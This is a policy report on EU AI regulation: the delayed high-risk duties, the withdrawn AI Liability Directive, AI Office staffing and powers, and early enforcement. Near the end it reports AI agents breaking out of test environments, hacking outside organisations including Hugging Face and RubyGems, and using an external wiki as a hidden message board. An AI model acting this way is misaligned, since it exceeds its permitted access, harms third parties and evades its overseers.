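Suppose an electricity company installs an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to prevent overloads on part of the grid. The model's developer never tested it with that grid's control software. The high-risk duties would require the agent's provider to test it for this purpose, make it keep logs, ensure that a person can override it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 55 obliges the model's developer to report serious incidents too, but it can only report those it learns about. If the agent misreads a signal and cuts off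 a hospital, the logs are the best evidence of whether the model was at fault, and a report could warn the model's other users.

In the financial statement attached to its proposal, the Commission wrote that AI agents "can operate autonomously and make decisions that may have significant consequences". It said the AI Office would have to deal with this in its wider role, but the same proposal postponed the rules on human oversight and logging.

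The second argument holds for critical infrastructure and perhaps for some products, where one faulty model could injure many people at once. It is much weaker for most of the other listed uses. A biased CV-screening tool does harm, but stricter rules for it would not make a frontier model less capable of helping with a cyberattack. The high-risk duties had also not yet taken effect, so the Omnibus prolonged a gap in protection rather than removing existing protection. Still, legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for critical infrastructure alone, but they gave all eight listed areas the same delay.

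The delay may also have an indirect effect. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a position paper by a digital industry trade association, asked legislators in February to deal with the deadlines first. They could then "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice" and decide where to improve it. The association saw the delay as a first step towards larger changes, which gives some support to EDRi's warning about precedent. It is unclear whether those changes would ever include Article 55, since the association's complaint about timing was that standards and guidance were missing, and frontier developers already had the Code.

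### Whether missing standards explain the delay

The official reason is true, but the standards bodies were not the only ones behind schedule, and the EU institutions were partly excusing their own lateness. In recital 40 the legislators also blame the late arrival of "common specifications, and alternative guidance", which come from the Commission, and the slow appointment of national authorities, which is up to the member states. When the Commission proposed the delay, it was still preparing twelve sets of guidelines, including the one on which systems count as high-risk.

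Missing standards also explain the Commission's proposal better than the final law. The Commission suggested that the duties start soon after the standards are ready, which would make sense if standards were the only obstacle. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. These make planning easier, but the length of the delay no longer depends on the missing standards that officially justified it. Late standards also don't explain the narrower definition of a safety component or the separate treatment of machinery, which the legislators justified mainly as ways to clarify the law and avoid overlaps.

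The Code had served as a substitute for the missing standards for frontier developers. The Commission could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, since recital 40 mentions codes of practice among the tools that help companies comply. That would have been a bigger job, because the high-risk duties cover uses ranging from exam grading to lifts, while the Code's safety chapter addresses a few companies with similar products. Still, the difference between the two cases suggests that a lack of standards leads to postponement only when nobody produces a substitute in time.

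On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the people who write it have a large say in what the high-risk duties mean in practice. The Omnibus adds to their work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. If the standards for listed uses are not ready by 2 December 2027, the duties will begin without them unless Parliament and the Council vote for another delay.

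## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, dealt with compensation for people harmed by AI. Unlike the duties that the AI Omnibus postponed, it never became law. Authorities can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but victims get none of the money. To get compensation, they usually have to sue under national law and prove that the company was at fault, for example through negligence, and that its fault caused the damage. The Commission thought proving this could be excessively difficult with AI, because outsiders often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output.

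### What the proposal would have changed

Article 3 of the European Commission's proposal would have helped claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The claimant would have had to show that the claim was plausible, and the court would have had to protect trade secrets and limit the order to what was necessary. If a company being sued ignored the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question.

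Article 4 concerned causation. A court would presume that the company's fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it because the company ignored a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
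- The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

The presumption therefore covered only the link from fault to output, not from output to damage, and the company could rebut it. Someone suing the provider of a high-risk system also had to prove one of five listed failures, such as poor training data or inadequate human oversight. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the link from fault to output excessively difficult to prove.

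The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) used delivery drones and recruitment software as examples. In another example, invented for this report, a bank's credit-scoring software automatically rejects a baker's application for a business loan. She borrows elsewhere and pays €8,000 more in interest. She suspects that the company behind the software trained it on faulty data, and sues that company. The example assumes that the high-risk duties already apply and that her country's law allows compensation for this kind of financial loss.

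| What the baker needs | Without the directive | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Records of how the company trained the software | Depends on national court procedure | A court can order the company to disclose them |
| Proof that the company was at fault | She must provide it | She must provide it, unless the company ignores the order |
| Proof that the fault led to the refusal | She must provide it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
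| Proof that the refusal cost her €8,000 | She must provide it | She must provide it |

Suppose the records show that the company never checked its data for errors. Under the directive, the company would have to show that the software would have refused her anyway. Without it, she would need an expert to reconstruct the decision, possibly without access to the records.

The directive would not have helped a loan applicant if a loan officer had read an AI system's score and then rejected the application. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a person who acted on an AI system's information or advice.

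### The official reason and the reactions

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February, during the Paris summit, and presented it to Parliament the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) marked the directive for withdrawal, along with 36 other proposals. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, Euronews (2025) reported.

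Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission on LinkedIn of choosing legal uncertainty and "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" (Coulter, 2025, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*). Shortly before the withdrawal, though, he had said he would consider dropping the directive if it brought no added value (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

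The trade association CCIA Europe welcomed the withdrawal, while the consumer organisation BEUC regretted it in *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025). Peter van der Putten, an academic who also works for a software company, expected it to have little effect. He told ITPro (*The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*) that existing rules could resolve some claims and that others would probably have failed anyway.

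The Commission was right that the proposal was in trouble. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025), which criticises the withdrawal, gives the fullest account of the opposition to the proposal. By October 2024 France was telling other governments that the directive "does not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, and Czechia pointed out that nobody had shown court cases that made a new law necessary. Court-ordered disclosure was the most disputed part, because several countries had nothing like it.

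Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* lists Voss's own group, the centre-right EPP, among those that rejected it in committee.

However, the legislators had not spent long trying to agree. They had suspended work until the AI Act was finished, and the Commission did not send them an updated text until July 2024. It announced the withdrawal less than seven months later. At that point Poland, which chaired the Council, was interested in continuing, and Voss had planned votes for early 2026. The deadlock made the directive easy to give up, but it does not explain the Commission's timing.

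In April 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, asked the Commission to include an updated version of the directive in its coming simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Nannini adds that their letter alleged that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. If so, Parliament accepted a weaker Act in exchange for a directive that was never adopted. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

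### What the new product liability rules cover

The Commission had proposed the directive together with a revision of the EU's product liability rules, and the legislators did adopt that revision. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Older summaries say 9 December, because the EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

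The revised directive extends the definition of a product to software, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. DataGuidance points to a recital under which the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also has its own rules on disclosure, and courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when a case is too technically complex to prove. For the harms it covers, claimants therefore get much of what the withdrawn directive would have given them, and they do not have to prove fault.

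But it covers fewer people and fewer harms. Only natural persons can claim, so a company hacked by an AI agent, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's models in July 2026, cannot use it. Nannini lists the damage it covers as physical harm, damage to consumers' property and corrupted data. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so the baker could not use it either. It is also aimed at those who make or supply a product. If a delivery company ignores the instructions for its drone and the drone injures someone, the victim may have no defective product on which to base a claim. The withdrawn directive would have covered all of these cases, to the extent that national law allows compensation for the damage.

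Some experts thought that even the two directives together would have been inadequate. A July 2025 study for Parliament, summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, recommended liability without fault for high-risk systems.

### Whether the withdrawal made the law more complicated

The Commission presented the withdrawal as part of an effort to simplify EU law, but Nannini argues that it made the law more complicated. Without common rules on evidence and causation, a company that sells AI across the EU faces 27 national liability regimes. Large American companies can afford lawyers in every country, but a European start-up may not be able to, so a measure meant to help European competitiveness would protect the biggest foreign firms. Voss argued much the same in February 2025.

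The 27 regimes existed before the withdrawal, though, so the Commission only gave up a chance to reduce complexity, and the reduction would have been small. The proposal left each country to define fault, decide which kinds of damage a court can compensate and set time limits for claims. Countries could also keep rules more favourable to claimants. Companies would still have faced 27 regimes, but with a common minimum.

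Nannini's figures on cost don't show that differences between liability laws are expensive. He cites research finding that the GDPR cut companies' profits by 8.1% on average, and by more at small firms. But the GDPR is a single regulation that applies across the EU, so its costs are at least partly the costs of a uniform law. He also uses figures on tax and medical devices, which are weak evidence about liability for AI.

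The Commission's own *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), updated that July, gives Nannini's argument better support. It repeats an estimate that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. It also names Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal as countries whose AI strategies mention steps to clarify liability. If several of them pass different laws, Nannini's prediction will come true. So far his argument is stronger as a warning than as a description of the withdrawal's effects, and it concerns start-ups more than frontier developers, most of which can afford the legal costs.

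### The calls for a new law in autumn 2026

Incidents with AI agents in 2026 revived interest in AI liability. On 22 October, in a debate on global AI governance, Socialist and Green members of Parliament called for new liability rules. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies with the maker of a phone charger that explodes, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

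Benifei made the legal case in an interview that month. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports him saying that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when a system acts autonomously. In the same debate, Voss included liability in his proposal for an international inspection regime.

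Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover certain aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Virkkunen had taken a similar line at a summit in Dublin a week earlier, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

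Pointing to the AI Act is a weak answer to Benifei, because he objects that the Act doesn't compensate victims. But a new proposal would meet the same opposition from national governments as the old one unless they have changed their minds, and nothing in the October debate suggested that they had.

### What frontier safety lost

The best argument that the withdrawal weakened frontier safety is that liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, and could have added a second way to enforce the frontier rules. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Only the Commission can enforce Article 55, but victims could have sued even if the Commission hesitated for political reasons.

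But the 2022 proposal would have done little of this. If someone had used a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon, Recital 15 would probably have excluded the victims' claims, because a person had acted on information from the system. The proposal suited cases in which an AI agent does the damage itself, such as an autonomous cyberattack. Even then, the victim would have had to prove that the developer had breached a duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The most useful evidence would have been in the developer's test results and its report to the AI Office, but courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one.

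The Commission did not extend the directive to general-purpose models when it updated the text in July 2024, although by then the AI Act had a chapter on them. A study for Parliament recommended doing so that September. The legislators might have agreed, but many governments and members of Parliament already thought the narrower version went too far.

The directive also could hardly have applied before 2028. Parliament was not due to vote before February 2026, and after final adoption the member states would have had two years to write the rules into national law. The directive would have covered only damage that occurred after that deadline.

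The withdrawal was a modest loss for people like the baker. For frontier safety, it was mainly an ambiguous signal. The Commission had dropped a proposed AI law that industry disliked, but the proposal had already stalled, so developers could infer little about how the Commission would treat duties already in force. A new proposal would matter more to frontier developers if it let victims obtain evidence about general-purpose models, which the old one did not.

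## The AI Office's staff and its first year without power to fine

Only the Commission can enforce Article 55, and for the first year that the article applied, it could not force a developer to comply. Legislators had agreed on this delay in 2024, so it was not part of the EU's wider retreat on AI regulation, although the two coincided. However, the Commission did decide in 2025 how gently to treat companies during that year and which companies counted as providers. It was also still hiring the staff who would use its powers.

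### Duties without penalties

The gap comes from Article 113, which made the model duties apply before the Commission's powers to investigate and fine. The gap was already in the text that the legislators signed on 13 June 2024, which is reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. When they postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, they could have postponed these powers too, but the amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps the powers' original start date.

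During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how providers could better assess and reduce risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative".

The office depended on that cooperation. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, quotes a 2026 parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said that requests for information and access to models would "become mandatory" in August. Until then, companies could refuse such requests. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model that had alarmed members of Parliament, but the Commission could not have used the AI Act to demand that access.

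The arrangement looked weak in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, though the main ones did not take effect until August.

The Commission probably cannot fine a company for a single failure during the first year, such as reporting an incident late in January 2026, because EU law generally rules out penalties that did not apply at the time. But if a company released a model in October 2025 without assessing its risks and still had not done so a year later, it would be breaking the law while fines were available. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the Commission five years to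 impose a fine, and for continuing conduct that period starts only when the conduct ends. Developers therefore had some reason to comply early, especially with duties that would take months to carry out.

### What the Commission promised signatories

The European Commission chose to be lenient when it published the Code in July 2025. It wrote in its questions and answers on the final text that some signatories might not carry out every commitment immediately. For the first year, the AI Office would treat these signatories as acting in good faith and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In separate answers for companies considering signing, the Commission wrote more cautiously that the office would "not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments. It gave cybersecurity measures as an example of something that might take time.

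The first wording is close to a promise, while the second leaves the office free to object if a signatory makes no effort. Both deal with companies that need time to put the Code into practice and don't excuse a company that signs it and then ignores it.

The law firm William Fry argued in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the leniency could create a two-tier system, with signatories shielded for a year while other companies faced "immediate legal risk", which made the Code less voluntary than described. This overstates the difference during that year, since the Commission could not fine the other companies either. The advantage of signing may last longer than the year, though. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in signatories, while companies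 that do not sign can expect more requests for information and must provide more detail.

The Commission could not yet impose fines, so its promise gave up little except the chance to say publicly that a signatory was breaking the law. Such a statement might have embarrassed a company that advertises its concern for safety.

### Who counts as a provider

On 18 July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025).

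The Commission had first considered a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the consultation paper. Raising it tenfold removed some small models from the class and spared their developers the paperwork required by Article 53. The change made no difference at the frontier, because the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations, a hundred times the new threshold.

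The guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Hardly anyone who adapts a frontier model uses that much, so the safety duties normally stay with the original developer.

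This makes sense for a business that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance. It makes less sense when someone strips the safeguards from a model with public weights, because removing them can take a tiny fraction of the original computation and still make the model much more dangerous. The original developer must consider that possibility before release, but the person who removes the safeguards would probably have no obligations under Article 55. Using computation as the measure, as the Act also does, explains this gap better than any wish to please frontier developers.

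### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The Commission's powers range from requesting documents to imposing fines. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* pages, and on the implementing regulation.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and information (Article 91) | Demand the records that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance | It must state the purpose and set a deadline |
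| Evaluation and access (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it | It must consult the AI Board, and must either lack sufficient information from Article 91 or be investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require new safeguards, it needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
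| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

Even if the Commission believes that a model could help someone build a weapon, it cannot require new safeguards based on documents alone. It must first test the model or have experts test it, so the AI Office's technical ability matters. If the office cannot carry out a convincing evaluation, it is left with less targeted measures, such as restricting the model or fining its developer for breaching Article 55.

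In its implementing regulation, the Commission gave itself broad access to models for testing. It may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. It may also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers try. The regulation is dated 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

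In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A company could challenge such an order in court, because none of the four articles in the table mentions interim measures and the Commission added them in rules that were supposed to set out procedure. Still, the Commission had little reason to add them if it was trying to avoid confrontation with frontier developers.

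Refusing to hand over a document carries the same maximum fine as breaching Article 55, which is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has only one ceiling. He calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

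A provider can also avoid a dispute by offering safeguards, which the Commission may make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often promise to change their behaviour in return for an end to the investigation. The AI Office prefers to settle matters even earlier, through technical dialogues, and to use formal powers only where these are not enough. On its service desk page, the Commission calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says that in this respect "nothing changes in August".

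### What the figure of 36 counts

Five days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Office's "evaluation unit" had 36 staff. A Czech summary, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), wrongly gives this as the total number of officials enforcing the Act at European level.

The Commission's list of the office's units includes none by that name, so Stan most likely meant the AI safety unit, which deals with the most capable models. Virkkunen's parliamentary reply put that unit's staff at "over 40". The difference may come from vacancies or from how each count treats temporary staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, which is consistent with about half of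 them working on safety.

Older figures come from Voss (2024), a December article in *Getting serious about AI rules*, and from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025. Transformer's account also covers the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

| Body or unit | Date | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all units | December 2024 | About 85, of whom some 30 worked on the AI Act |
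| AI Office, all units | Autumn 2025 | More than 125 |
| AI Office, all units | 2026, before August | More than 140 |
| AI safety unit | 2026, before August | Over 40 |
| "Evaluation unit", probably the same one | July 2026 | 36 |
| Safety and compliance units together | August 2026 | 71 |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 were technical |

Comparing the UK institute's 250 staff with the AI Office's 140 overstates the office's capacity for frontier safety work, because many of its staff don't work on frontier safety. The European Commission lists a unit for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", for example. A fairer comparison is between the institute's 90 technical staff and the 40 or so people in the office's safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. The British institute also has no law to enforce, so its researchers can spend their time on testing,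 while the EU's safety unit has to supervise companies as well.

The institute also started with a larger budget. Transformer cites figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, which put the institute's starting budget at £100 million and the AI Office's at €46.5 million.

The Code's drafters wanted its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. With forty people, the unit would have roughly three to eight for each company. That is enough to read risk reports closely and ask difficult questions, but probably not enough to evaluate several frontier models at once, since each developer releases new models often and may have hundreds of people who know them better.

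The AI Office is adding staff, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same jobs as the roughly 40 posts that Politis, which describes the job advertisements, expects across the safety and compliance units during 2027. They would bring the two units to about 110 people. In December 2024, Voss had asked for at least 200 in those units. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and eight think tanks repeated that number in an open letter in 2026.

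Some of the new recruits will do work other than examining models. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. The AI Omnibus has since given the office sole supervision of most applications that companies build on their own models. If the new staff mainly supervise chatbots and coding assistants, the office will grow without gaining more people to examine the underlying models.

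### Outside experts and outside money

The Commission can make up for part of the staff shortage with outside experts. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Their subjects include systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods.

The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. The Commission can also appoint panel members to test a model without a separate selection procedure. But the Commission took almost fifteen months to choose the members after adopting the rules for setting up the panel in March 2025, so nobody could issue an alert for ten months of the first year.

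Outside evaluators can also be hard to find. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether it can protect confidential information. These checks are sensible, but people who know how to test frontier models often learned by working with the companies that build them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff.

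The Commission can also buy technical help. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million for assistance with AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. That amount is useful for designing tests, but it is less than the tens of millions of euros that the Commission estimated one training run at the 10^25 threshold would cost.

A tip from an engineer who knows which test a company skipped can save the AI Office's small team months of searching. By August 2026 the office had opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Code's drafters had asked for a whistleblowing channel a year earlier.

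### What staffing reveals about willingness

The AI Office was short of staff before the political retreat began. Voss called it "massively understaffed" in December 2024, two months before the Paris summit, and its staff then grew by about two thirds while EU leaders were talking about simplification. Someone trying to weaken enforcement of the frontier rules would not have expanded the office responsible for it.

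Transformer attributes the slow hiring mostly to bureaucracy. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruits had to be EU citizens, there was pressure to balance nationalities, and some candidates took other jobs during the months of waiting. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until the summer of 2026.

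These obstacles do not entirely excuse the EU, because governments can remove them. Britain let its institute pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. The EU had known since 2024 when its powers would begin, yet it was still advertising dozens of posts when they took effect. Torchio and Goodger had urged it in September 2025 to step up recruitment, especially of technical experts. The delay suggests that preparing for enforcement was not a high priority, though that is a less serious failing than not wanting to enforce.

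A larger team would not guarantee tough enforcement either. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act. The Commission had more staff for that law and long experience with competition cases, and it opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, but none of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

The Commission's willingness to use its powers is easier to judge from those that need few people. A small team can write to every major developer and demand its risk assessment, as the AI Office began to do in late August 2026. It can also fine a company that refuses to answer, and it does not need to test a model first. The Commission could not plausibly blame a shortage of engineers for letting such a refusal pass. But a shortage could explain a year without evaluating a frontier model, so outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the Commission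 was unable or unwilling to do so.

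## How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models, and it did so for much of that spring. It was mainly interested in new models with strong hacking abilities, which could help defenders find flaws in European software or help attackers exploit them.

### The spring talks on access

Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused most of the concern. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the company declined in early May to discuss it with members of Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company.

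Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said publicly that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, according to KFGO. He said the talks with Anthropic were good, but that it was too early to speculate about the result. The EU had not yet decided who would use the access. The Decoder reports that Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's technology department as candidates.

On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that the office's discussions with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. She added that Anthropic had signed the Code and would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access in person, according to Bloomberg Government's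 *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

Anthropic offered ENISA access before August, as Pisonero Hernández mentions. By 10 September the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the timeline in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The EU seems to have negotiated this access, although both companies knew that the Commission would soon be able to demand it.

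### The incidents of July 2026

In late July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left its restricted environment during a test and reached the internet. Over five days the agent broke into several outside computers on its way into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said that Irregular, a company it had hired to help with testing, had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding".

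In August OpenAI disclosed a similar error involving the same contractor. Reuters reported that OpenAI had widened its own investigation after finding evidence of other breakouts.

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before telling the public. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in contact with the companies, expected more information, and would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models still being tested, but the companies evidently thought it wise to report the incidents.

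### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A company that ignores such a request does not immediately face a fine, but the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

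In an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked how developers protect their models, and the buildings and machines the models run on, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These questions closely follow the Code's safety chapter, and most would have been relevant even if no model had escaped from a test.

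News reports differ on who received these questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had to explain their measures on safety, security and training. An AFP story in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, also gives a figure of more than 30, without a breakdown. Euractiv reports that the 30 or more companies had to answer questions about copyright, and that only some developers of the "most advanced" models received the safety questions.

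The Commission's statements support Euractiv's account. The most specific account is an interview with Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that Regnier later described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and another on copyright and transparency. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which implies that other recipients did not.

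Article 55 also supports this reading, because it binds only providers of models with systemic risk. MLex and AFP probably counted the two strands together. The Commission has not named the recipients or said how many had to answer safety questions.

The choice of recipients was unusual for a first enforcement action. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. Agence Europe reported that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. In mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, though it said it was in close contact with both. The companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems may have avoided the first round of formal questions because they were already talking to the regulator.

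That approach is defensible if the talks produce the same information, and it fits the Commission's stated preference for technical dialogue over formal powers. But a company can be fined for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, while it does not risk a fine for leaving something out of an informal answer.

### September's warnings

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and told reporters, "We have seen many losses of control recently." Cornelißen places the wiki in Graz, Austria, while a Deccan Chronicle headline calls it German (*EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*).

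Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Code gives companies at most 15 days to report a serious incident. Cornelißen cites an article in The Next Web saying that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. This doesn't prove that OpenAI reported late. The company could have informed the AI Office long before it informed the public, which the Commission could settle by publishing the date it received the report. The episode also may not count as a serious incident under the Act.

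On 11 September, outside researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a software distribution service. The same day, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could require them to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" their models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

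A spokesman's warning does not bind the Commission. In July 2025 Regnier ruled out delaying the high-risk duties, but the Commission later proposed a delay. Still, his September 2026 statement that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper makes inaction more awkward.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

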